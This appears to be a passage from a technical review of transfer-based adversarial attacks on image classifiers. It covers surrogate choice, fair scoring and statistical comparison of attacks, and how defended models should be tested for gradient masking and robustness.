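A model trained to resist attacks can be a very good surrogate. Awad and colleagues repeated their experiment with adversarially trained versions of the four small networks, which had trained on perturbations of up to 2 levels. They tested all eight surrogates on eight larger architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The average victim accuracy was:

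| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better than ordinary ones on all 32 pairs with adversarially trained victims and on 27 of the 32 pairs with ordinary victims. The exceptions were mostly pairs with closely related architectures. For example, attacks from ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks from adversarially trained DenseNet-121. Among ordinary victims, the gains were largest when convolutional surrogates attacked ViT-Base. Using an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 instead of an ordinary one lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 60.4% to 40.0%.

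Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that many models share. In their example, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded to feather texture and background. A few pictures are weak evidence for this. The comparison is also confounded because the team trained the robust networks itself but used TensorFlow's published weights for the ordinary ones. If the published convolutional networks were trained with augmentation that the robust ones were not, that may explain part of the gap.

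The strength of the adversarial training also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that as they raised the perturbation limit used in training from zero, transfer improved and then got worse. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Adversarial training smooths the loss, so its gradient changes less from one image to the next, but most of this benefit comes at small limits. As the limit grows, the surrogate's gradients keep becoming less similar to those of ordinary victim models. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* uses a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 limit of only 0.1, less than a two-hundredth of the L2 size that an attack with an L∞ limit of 16/255 can reach.

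A slightly robust surrogate is most useful when the victim's architecture is unknown or the victim is itself adversarially trained. In a comparison of attacks, however, it can push every success rate close to the maximum. PGD attacks from Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained surrogate had success rates of 95.7% to 98.8% on ImageNette at 16/255, which leaves almost no room to measure a better attack's advantage. At 8/255 the range was 52.1% to 68.7%.

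### Undertrained surrogates

An earlier way to improve a surrogate was to stop its training early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of five architectures throughout training and attacked them with a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM reduced the average accuracy of five victim models to 18.6% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet-18, and to 3.0% when it was the best intermediate copy.

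The gains from undertraining the surrogate were smaller on ImageNet and depended on the architecture. Average victim accuracy under MI-FGSM fell from 19.1% to 8.7% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and from 13.0% to 9.4% with ResNet-18, but did not fall with MobileNetV2 (22.1% and 22.4%). Undertraining did not help robust surrogates either.

Miller and Vosoughi chose the best surrogate using results on the victim models. But for nearly all the attacks, the same surrogate was best for every victim, so an attacker could have found it by testing on other models.

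Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, in *Going Further* (2023), traced the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images) and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to all nine victims peaked between epochs 51 and 55, but there was no such peak when the learning rate stayed constant. On ImageNet, transfer to convolutional victims also peaked soon after a drop in the learning rate, but transfer to two vision transformers levelled off at a low success rate.

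The peak coincided with a drop in sharpness, which is how much small changes to the surrogate's weights affect its loss. Training methods that reduce sharpness directly have since made early stopping largely unnecessary. One of them, SAM, raised the average success rate in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette test from 59.1% to 86.2%.

An undertrained surrogate can hide the benefit of momentum. With a fully trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, average victim accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.2% under I-FGSM and 18.6% under MI-FGSM. With an undertrained ResNet-18, it was 3.1% and 3.0%. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the smaller gap to the undertrained surrogate's smoother loss, which has fewer local maxima for momentum to escape. Accuracy was also so close to zero that there was little room for a difference.

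Every attack in a comparison has to run on the same surrogate weights. If a new method uses a robust or undertrained surrogate and MI-FGSM uses an ordinary one, readers cannot tell whether the method or the surrogate made the difference. For ImageNet classifiers, a reasonable set of surrogates is an ordinary ResNet-50, an ordinary vision transformer and an ensemble of three or four networks, tested on victims that include at least one model family not found among the surrogates. A slightly robust ResNet-50 is worth adding when the study makes claims about a model's safety.

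## Scoring transfer and comparing attacks fairly

Two laboratories can run the same attack on the same surrogate and publish different success rates because they chose, saved or resized the images differently. A researcher can keep these choices under control by working in this order:

1. Choose the test images, and put others aside for tuning.
2. Run each victim on the unaltered images and record its mistakes.
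3. Make the adversarial examples on the surrogate, and check that they stay within the limit.
4. Save them as 8-bit PNG files.
5. Reload the files and resize them as each victim requires.
6. Count the victim's errors.

### Images that the victim already gets wrong

Suppose a victim model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 unaltered images. After the attack, it misclassifies 480, including 190 of those 200. The raw success rate is 48%, but the attack caused only 290 new errors. Those errors are 36% of the 800 images the model had classified correctly.

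The problem can be much worse with defended models. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks classified correctly, but some of the victims were not among those four networks. One adversarially trained victim misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images and 22.1% of the examples made with I-FGSM, which the paper calls PGD. The results table lists 22.1% as the attack's success rate, although the attack did not raise the error rate. Readers can spot this only because the table also gives the victim's accuracy on unaltered images.

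One solution is to keep only the images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) does this in its benchmark, TA-Bench, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) recommends it. But each new victim changes the set. A victim with 60% accuracy removes at least 40% of the images, and those that remain are easier to classify than average and probably harder to attack.

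Li and colleagues report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images instead of a success rate, so that later researchers can add victims without choosing the images again. Those researchers still have to report each new victim's accuracy on unaltered images.

A study that only compares attacks can use a separate image set for each victim, which keeps more images, but a study that compares victims needs a common set. Both should publish the file names of the images they use.

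### Saving the examples as image files

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so if an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 109.6, saving the image changes that value to 109 or 110. A score computed before saving therefore applies to an image that an attacker could not send in an ordinary file.

Rounding to the nearest level changes each value by at most 0.5, which is small compared with the typical change that I-FGSM or MI-FGSM makes at a limit of 16. Rounding matters much more for attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a white-box test on CIFAR-100 images in which, after rounding, I-FGSM examples still fooled Inception v3 97.16% of the time and MI-FGSM examples 98.74%. Examples from Carlini–Wagner, which minimises the perturbation, succeeded only 24.08% of the time. The I-FGSM and MI-FGSM examples had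 a maximum perturbation of 0.3, or about 77 levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, so rounding may reduce the success of a 16-level attack somewhat more.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, reported success rates only after rounding pixel values. If rounding made an example fail, the method changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

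Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding. A change of +9.6 then becomes +9, while −9.6 becomes −10, so the whole image gets slightly darker. Truncation can also push a change past the limit. If an attack lowers a pixel value of 100 by 16, floating-point error may leave 83.99999, which truncates to 83, a change of 17. In Zhu and colleagues' test, truncation lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 to 95.90%.

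Rounding correctly can still break the limit if the original image has fractional values, as it does after resizing. With a limit of 16, the attack may lower a value of 100.3 to 84.3, and rounding to 84 makes the change 16.3. Resizing the original and rounding it to whole levels before the attack avoids this.

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues recommend saving examples as PNG or JPEG before testing them. PNG is better for a baseline because it stores the rounded values exactly. JPEG compression alters them again, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues class it as a defence. A study that saves its examples as JPEGs is testing the attack against a defence and should report that result separately.

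Scoring the examples before saving and again after reloading is an easy check for saving or loading errors. A difference of a few images is normal, but a large one suggests truncation, swapped colour channels or a wrong pixel scale.

### Resizing for each victim

Victim models often have their own preprocessing steps. For the ResNet-50 victim, TA-Bench enlarges each image to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224. The crop removes 23% of the area, along with any perturbation there. Enlarging the image also blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raised one pixel by 16 and lowered its neighbour by 16, a new pixel halfway between them shows no change, whereas it keeps the full change if both rose by 16. Resizing therefore weakens fine-grained noise more than smooth patterns.

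Li and colleagues measured how the victim models' usual preprocessing affects transfer, using I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% when they received the images directly and 87.79% when they preprocessed them as usual. Because the victims had classified all the original images correctly, the attack's success rate was 13.84% without preprocessing and 12.21% with it, a relative drop of about 12%.

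Zhao and colleagues instead resize and crop the originals before the attack and don't process the adversarial images afterwards. They treat any later processing as a defence and test it separately. Li and colleagues argue that leaving these steps out exaggerates the threat, because deployed models normally include them and the attacker doesn't know them. Both arguments are reasonable. Researchers can skip these steps when studying how perturbations transfer between networks, but should include them when making claims about deployed systems.

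The best check at this stage is to send the unaltered images through the same saving, reloading and resizing. If a victim's accuracy on them is far below its published figure, the program may be using the wrong normalisation or interpolation. Accuracy near zero usually means that the labels are in a different order, for example if one model has an extra "background" label that shifts the others by one. Without this check, mismatched labels look like an attack that succeeds almost every time.

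### Choosing the denominator

Researchers calculate the transfer rate by dividing the number of victim errors by either the number of images tested or the number that fooled the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues compared these two methods. Researchers should state in their tables which one they used.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose a third measure for comparing victims that differ in robustness. They divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same victim. Suppose an attack transfers to an ordinary victim 45% of the time and to a robust one 20% of the time, while the white-box rates are 100% and 40%. The normalised rates are 0.45 and 0.50, so relative to a white-box attack, the transferred examples are slightly more effective on the robust victim.

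This measure needs a strong white-box attack. If the robust victim's gradients are misleading and the white-box attack succeeds only 10% of the time, the normalised rate rises to 2.0, although transfer hasn't improved.

### Statistical uncertainty

A success rate of p measured on n images has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a measured success rate is ±3.1 percentage points when the rate is 50% and ±1.9 points when it is 10%. With 5,000 images, it is ±1.4 points at 50%. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

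The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of images. Random starts and random transformations add variation between runs, and retraining the surrogate adds more. In the first version of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (2023), Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time because they involve no randomness. The other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. None of the papers that proposed the 23 attacks included statistical analysis.

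For two attacks on the same images, comparing separate intervals wastes information. Both attacks usually succeed on the easy images and fail on the hard ones, so only the images on which they disagree show which attack is better. Suppose a new attack and MI-FGSM give these results on one victim:

| | New attack succeeds | New attack fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MI-FGSM succeeds | 310 | 40 | 350 |
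| MI-FGSM fails | 70 | 580 | 650 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The success rates are 38% and 35%, each with an interval of about ±3 points. If we treat the rates as independent, the difference is 3.0 ± 4.2 points, which is not convincing evidence that they differ.

McNemar's test uses only the 110 images on which exactly one of the two attacks succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, each would succeed on about 55 of these, with a standard deviation of √110 / 2, or 5.2. The new attack succeeded on 70. Equally good attacks would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of about 0.006, so the new attack is very probably better on this victim. The paired difference is 3.0 ± 2.0 points.

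Readers can't run this test from the two success rates alone. Rates of 38% and 35% could come from as few as 30 disagreements, all won by the new attack, or from as many as 730, split 380 to 350. Winning all 30 would be overwhelming evidence that the new attack transfers better, but a 380 to 350 split could easily be chance. Papers should therefore report the outcome for every image, or at least the two disagreement counts.

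Averages over several victims need another method, because the same image may be easy to attack on all of them. A bootstrap works well here. It draws 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two attacks' averages over all victims. The middle 95% of the differences from several thousand draws gives the confidence interval. Each draw has to use the same images for both attacks and every victim.

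### Baselines that flatter a new attack

A precise measurement doesn't help if the baseline is weak. Several later gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark do not beat VMI-FGSM, and the benchmark's results for input transformations, which alter the image before computing each gradient, show the same problem. The average success rates below include the surrogate:

| Attack | Average |
|---|---:|
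| MI-FGSM, with no transformation | 38.3% |
| LPM | 39.7% |
| ATTA | 40.2% |
| MaskBlock | 41.8% |
| DIM | 49.6% |
| DEM | 68.1% |

DIM (called DI in some papers), the oldest transformation attack in the benchmark, randomly resizes the image and pads it before computing the gradient. LPM, ATTA and MaskBlock came later but score 8 to 10 points lower, though all three would look like progress in a paper that compared them only with MI-FGSM. DEM, which averages the gradients of several differently resized copies, has a higher average score than seven of the 15 attacks listed after it. Wang and colleagues call it unfair that several papers on input transformations used gradient-based attacks as their baselines.

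Zhao and colleagues found a related problem in about half of the earlier studies they examined, which compared an old attack with a combination of the old and new attacks. For example, the paper that introduced TI, which averages gradients over shifted copies of the image, compared DI alone with TI and DI together. This shows that adding TI to DI helps, but not whether TI is better than DI. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two directly, TI was consistently worse.

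Unequal tuning can also make a comparison unfair. If researchers try 20 settings for their own attack and run MI-FGSM with its defaults, the new attack benefits both from the tuning and from chance, because they report the best of 20 results. Li and colleagues tuned the methods they compared on 500 images that were not in the test set. They chose settings using the same 10 victim models they tested on, which is a weakness, but they reached largely the same conclusions on 15 more models.

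Attacks designed for different norms also need a common limit. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) clipped perturbations to an L∞ limit to compare FGSM and I-FGSM with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and used SSIM to compare image similarity.

### Matching the cost of two attacks

If VMI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM, the reason could be its correction formula or just its additional gradients. A fair comparison gives MI-FGSM the same number, but the way it uses them matters:

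| Attack | Steps | Gradients per step | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard MI-FGSM | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| VMI-FGSM with 20 samples | 10 | 21 | 210 |
| MI-FGSM with more steps | 210 | 1 | 210 |
| MI-FGSM averaging 21 noisy copies | 10 | 21 | 210 |
| MI-FGSM averaging 21 DI copies | 10 | 21 | 210 |

Adding steps to a baseline attack matches the compute but makes a poor baseline. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks transferred best within ten steps and could transfer less well after that.

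Averaging noisy copies is a better match. At each step, the program adds different random noise to 21 copies of the current image and computes

ĝ = [g(xₜ + r₁) + … + g(xₜ + r₂₁)] / 21

It then normalises ĝ and adds it to the running sum as usual. The noise should have the same range as in VMI-FGSM, so that any remaining advantage for VMI-FGSM would come from its correction.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on variance tuning (VT), the technique behind VMI-FGSM, and on two other attacks that average many gradients, IR and TAIG. They compared each one with a simple baseline that used the same type of random change to the image and the same number of gradients per step. The baselines reduced the victim models' average accuracy more than the attacks did. This suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging gradients over altered images rather than from the original papers' formulas.

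The number of copies can also reverse a ranking. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 68.62% for VT with 20 copies and 65.38% for DI with one. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%, 7.8 points above VT's.

The 2026 benchmark has the same imbalance. It lists DIM, which takes one gradient per step in its standard form, at 49.6% and VMI-FGSM at 52.7%. Wang and colleagues do recommend that papers report how much computation each attack uses.

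Gradient counts are a good common unit when all the attacks use the same surrogate. Otherwise, a study should report running time on the same hardware and separately list any time spent training a surrogate or a generator.

### What the 2023 evaluations found

Zhao and colleagues divided their 23 attacks into five categories based on whether the main idea was to change the gradient update, the input image, the loss, the surrogate or the whole method of generating perturbations. They then compared attacks within each category under the same settings.

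DI did best among the five input attacks, and Admix, the newest, did very poorly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to input diversity, which they measured by how much each transformation changed the logit of the predicted label. DI had the largest value (0.23) and Admix the lowest (−0.035). The explanation is plausible, but five attacks are too few to establish it. Admix does better than single-copy DIM in the 2026 benchmark (56.6% to 49.6%), so its poor result depends on the settings.

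Almost all the attacks also produced more visible perturbations than I-FGSM at the same L∞ limit, according to five measures of image similarity. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several such measures alongside the limit.

TA-Bench covered more than 30 attacks and used ten models as both surrogates and victims. Its most useful finding is that an improvement over a weak attack may disappear when the starting point is stronger. Li and colleagues combined random noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, resizing and shifting with a momentum attack. This combination still takes one gradient per step. They then tested other techniques on top of both I-FGSM and the combination. Lower victim accuracy means a stronger attack:

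| Added technique | On top of I-FGSM | On top of the combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

FIA and NAA disrupt features in the surrogate's middle layers. NAA improved I-FGSM by almost 19 points but did not improve the stronger attack, and FIA made the stronger attack worse. The choice of momentum method also made little difference in the combination. Average accuracy was 42.46% with MI-FGSM's update, 42.45% with NI-FGSM's and 42.42% with the variant that looks ahead along the previous gradient.

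### Where the protocols disagree

The three large evaluations use quite different settings:

| | Zhao and colleagues | TA-Bench | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 that four networks get right | 5,000 that all victims get right | 1,000 from the 2017 competition |
| Limit | 16/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps (untargeted) | 10 for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative attacks | 100 | 10 |
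| Score | Success rate | Victim accuracy | Success rate |
| Main comparison | Within a category | On weak and strong starting attacks | Within a category |

Running every attack for ten steps makes results easy to compare with earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues object that some attacks are still improving at that point, while momentum attacks have already peaked. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows both problems. A ranking based only on ten steps may reflect how quickly the attacks converge.

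Wang and colleagues prefer to compare attacks within a category because techniques from different categories can be combined, so asking which is better may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues also isolate each attack's main idea, to show whether a new method can replace an old one. Li and colleagues prefer to test new techniques within a strong combination because attackers can use one, and because gains over plain I-FGSM may disappear there. A new attack should improve on both a simple baseline and a strong combination, and the paper can report results for each with and without the new technique.

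Researchers also disagree about the perturbation limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted success at 16/255 may come from general damage to the image rather than from a weakness that the models share. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255, or targeted attacks at 16/255, where general damage is unlikely to produce the chosen label. Nearly all targeted attacks at 4/255 fail, so that setting is too strict for most comparisons. The argument for keeping 16/255 is that baselines differ more there and older results use it. With either choice, it helps to include a control that changes every pixel value by +16 or −16 at random and is scored like any other attack. If random noise causes 10% errors and MI-FGSM causes 35%, general damage probably explains only a small part of MI-FGSM's success.

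*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that benchmarks underestimate transfer attacks because they use only undefended surrogates. The paper models attack and defence as a game, and letting the attacker also choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. Both criticisms can be true, since a test can exaggerate transfer between ordinary models and still underestimate what a well-prepared attacker could do to a defended one.

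### A checklist for reading a results table

- Find the denominator. If the table includes images that the victim already misclassified, look for its accuracy on unaltered images.
- Check whether the average includes the surrogate.
- Look for the limit, the norm, the step size and the number of steps. If the paper tests only one number of steps, the ranking may change at another.
- See whether the researchers tested saved 8-bit files, and whether they used each victim's normal resizing.
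- Count the gradients per image for every row. If the new attack uses 20 times as many as the baseline, look for a row that matches the cost.
- Identify the best earlier attack in the same category. For an input transformation, the table needs at least DIM with the same number of copies.
- Ask which images and models the researchers used for tuning, and whether they tuned the baselines too.
- With 1,000 images, treat a lead of less than about 4 points on one victim as uncertain unless the paper gives a paired test.
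- Compare the paper's MI-FGSM score with other papers that use the same models and settings. A much lower score may mean that the baseline has a bug.

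## Testing against defended models

Adversarial training, the most common defence against these attacks, trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Testing such a model with the baselines can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Some early defences looked strong because a single-step attack failed on them, and a current benchmark makes one defended model look weak because it counts images that the model probably misclassified before the attack.

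### How single-step training hides the gradient

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on examples from a single-step attack. The network resisted single-step attacks, and since multi-step attacks had transferred poorly in their tests, they expected it to resist black-box attacks as well. Tramèr and colleagues tested the network and found that it was still vulnerable to black-box attacks.

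The training procedure makes each adversarial example with the network's current gradient, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that example. The loss can fall without the network becoming robust if the gradient changes so that the attack moves the input in a harmless direction.

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2. Raising a certain group of pixels by 16 levels would increase the loss to 3.0 and cause an error, while lowering them by 16 would reduce it to 0.1. FGSM raises them. To become robust, the network has to reduce the loss of 3.0, which means moving its decision boundary. It is easier to add a small ripple in the loss, within a level or so of the original image, that reverses the slope there. FGSM then lowers the pixels and gets a loss of 0.1, so the training appears to have worked, even though raising the pixels by 16 would still give a loss of 3.0.

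The adversarially trained network shows gradient masking, which weakens attacks computed on it. This differs from label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3.

Other measurements fit this account. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient pointed the wrong way but had not vanished, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

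An attack can avoid the small-scale distortion of the loss around an image by starting a short distance away. With changes to each pixel value limited to 16, the network misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack, only slightly more than the 22.0% it misclassified without an attack. The error rate rose to 64.8% when the attack first randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 and then took a gradient step of 8. A two-step attack starting from the original image reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

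Adversarial examples made on an undefended surrogate can also get past the defence. The surrogate's loss lacks the ripples that mislead the defended model's gradient, so the surrogate's gradient still points towards an image that causes an error. One-step examples made on Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3% of images, almost ten percentage points more than white-box examples made on the defended model itself.

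### Training on other models' examples

Tramèr and colleagues closed the loophole with ensemble adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples by alternating at random between the network in training and one or more trained networks with fixed weights. The network cannot weaken the examples from the fixed networks by changing its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them.

They trained two versions of Inception v3 this way, with two and three fixed networks, and one Inception-ResNet v2 with two. They then attacked each with examples from three networks that had played no part in the training. The table gives error rates at a limit of 16, with the worst result from any of the transferred attacks in the last column:

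| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble (two fixed networks) | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble (three fixed networks) | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
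| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble models were the best defences against transferred attacks, but the single-step models would have ranked first if only white-box FGSM-style attacks had been used.

However, the models trained with ensemble adversarial training still failed against stronger white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and the attack with a random first step caused about as many errors on them as on the Inception v3 model trained with single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues therefore judged the method ineffective in the white-box setting.

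### What momentum did to these defences

The transfer results looked good partly because the available transfer attacks were weak. Dong and colleagues attacked the same three ensemble-trained models with MI-FGSM, using only images that every network in the study classified correctly. They first made examples on each of four ordinary networks separately. They then attacked six networks at once, the four ordinary ones and the two defended models that were not the victim. The success rates are in the order FGSM / I-FGSM / MI-FGSM:

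| Victim | One surrogate (lowest to highest) | Six surrogates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 11.3–14.6 / 7.5–9.3 / 15.1–26.1 | 15.4 / 18.6 / 37.6 |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 10.9–13.2 / 6.4–8.9 / 15.2–21.7 | 15.0 / 18.7 / 40.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 4.8–7.5 / 4.1–6.2 / 7.8–15.7 | 6.4 / 9.9 / 23.3 |

With a single surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the defended models on 7.8% to 26.1% of images, about a third as often as it fooled ordinary ones. With six surrogates, it fooled them on 23.3% to 40.3%. FGSM gained almost nothing from the additional surrogates, so a study that used only FGSM would have missed most of the defended models' vulnerability.

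The six-surrogate figures assume an attacker who knows something about the defence. When one of the defended Inception v3 models was the victim, the surrogates included the other, which has the same architecture and very similar training. The six-surrogate attacks also took 20 steps rather than ten. The Inception-ResNet v2 result is less affected by similarity between surrogate and victim, since no surrogate had both its architecture and its training. In earlier tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the most effective transferred attack raised that model's error rate by only 6.8 percentage points, equivalent to about 8.5% of the images it normally classified correctly.

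### Why resisting transfer is the weaker claim

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, which are much harder to evade by bending the gradient near the image. At a limit of 8, its accuracy depended heavily on where the attack's gradients came from:

| Source of the gradients | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
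| A separately trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% | – |
| The same architecture with ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% | – |

The network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images, so PGD examples from the normally trained network cost it only 1.3 points. Anyone who ran just that test might conclude that the network was nearly immune, yet white-box PGD with 20 steps brought its accuracy down to 45.8%. (The fair comparison with the copy's 64.2% is the 50.0% in the same column, because both attacks took seven steps.)

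Every transferred example is one of the perturbations that the limit allows. A model that withstands all allowed perturbations therefore withstands the transferred ones too, but the reverse does not follow. In symbols, for any attack that stays within the limit,

accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation ≤ accuracy under that attack

White-box and transfer tests both give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a good white-box attack usually gives a much tighter bound. When a transfer attack gives the tighter bound, as it did for the Inception v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, the white-box attack has missed errors it should have found.

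Mądry and colleagues found that training a network against a stronger attack made transferred examples less effective against it. Adversarial training probably changes the network's gradients, so an ordinary network's gradients would be a poor guide to attacking it. Examples from an adversarially trained copy of the defended network worked better than those from an ordinary network, presumably because training had changed the copy's gradients in the same way.

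### Black-box attacks on RobustBench models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning for each model. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran black-box attacks on nine of its ImageNet models at the leaderboard's perturbation limit of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer, so an existing mistake that stayed the same did not count.

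The table shows four of the victims. The two ResNets had standard adversarial training. The other two models are much larger, and their training also used extensive data augmentation and pretraining. The surrogate for MI-FGSM was an ordinary WideResNet-50-2. Square, a query-based attack, needs no surrogate. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 1,000 queries per image.

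| Victim | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | Square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 16.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 8.7% |

AutoAttack succeeded on at least 26 times as many images as MI-FGSM for each of these models. MI-FGSM's results also didn't show which of the two ResNets was more robust. Its success rate was 0.4 points higher on ResNet-50, which was the more robust of the two under AutoAttack, and with 5,000 images that difference is within the margin of error.

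MI-FGSM was strong enough at this limit to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on 57.8% of images. Raising the limit to 16/255 increased its success rate to 88.8% against that model, but only to 10.5% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a reasonable guide to black-box robustness, with one exception. The second-ranked model on the leaderboard mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. MI-FGSM fooled it on 2.0% of images, more often than it fooled either ResNet in the table. They suggest that the ordinary network makes the mixture vulnerable to adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates. The success rates are low, but a white-box ranking alone would not have revealed this weakness.

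### The 40% floor in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues seems to contradict these low rates. At 16/255, the attack success rates against its adversarially trained model are 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for MI-FGSM. By this measure, the defended model is much easier to attack than the undefended ViT, where MI-FGSM's success rate is 14.5%.

The likely explanation is that the benchmark's score counts every adversarial image the victim mislabels, even if the victim also mislabels the original. The results tables have no row for unaltered images, so the victim's clean error rate has to be estimated.

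The least successful untargeted attack on this victim, a generator-based method called ADA, has a success rate of 38.4%. Attacks rarely correct more mistakes than they cause, so the victim's clean error rate is probably no higher than that.

The RobustBench study allows a rough lower estimate of the victim's clean error rate in the benchmark. At 16/255, MI-FGSM changed the answers of three ResNets with standard adversarial training on 10.0% to 12.4% of images. If a model gets an image wrong after an attack, either it was already wrong or the attack changed its answer. So if the benchmark's victim behaves like those ResNets, its clean error rate is at least 40.6% − 12.4%, or about 28%.

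On these estimates, roughly 70% to 95% of the errors credited to MI-FGSM were there before the attack. The lower figure is uncertain because the two studies used different victims and surrogates. But even if MI-FGSM changed the answer on 20% of images, about half of the errors would predate it. Zhao and colleagues measured the same effect on another defended victim, whose error rate I-FGSM did not raise.

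The clean error rate makes a large difference to what the scores mean. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each attack would have spoiled, assuming that it corrected no existing mistakes:

| Clean error rate | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| 34% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| 38% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

Anyone with the model can replace this estimate with a measurement by running the 1,000 unaltered images through it.

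The three baselines barely raise the victim's error rate above its high floor, but stronger transfer attacks cause errors on at least another 30% of the images. At the same limit, adversarial examples from DRA's fine-tuned ResNet-50 raise the victim's error rate to 70.8%, and OPS raises it to 60.9%.

### Judging a defence

If a defended model classifies an image correctly but misclassifies a transferred adversarial version within the perturbation limit it is meant to resist, that version is a counterexample to the claim of robustness. This holds whether or not the model's gradients are reliable, so every white-box study should include a transfer test.

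Passing a baseline is not sufficient. The ensemble-trained models did well until someone added momentum and more surrogates, and the CIFAR-10 network lost almost nothing to examples from an ordinary network while more than half of its answers were wrong under white-box PGD. A defence also needs a strong white-box test such as AutoAttack, together with checks that its gradients are usable. Any of these results suggests gradient masking:

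- Transferred examples cause more errors than the white-box attack at the same limit.
- A single step from a random starting point beats two or more steps from the original image.
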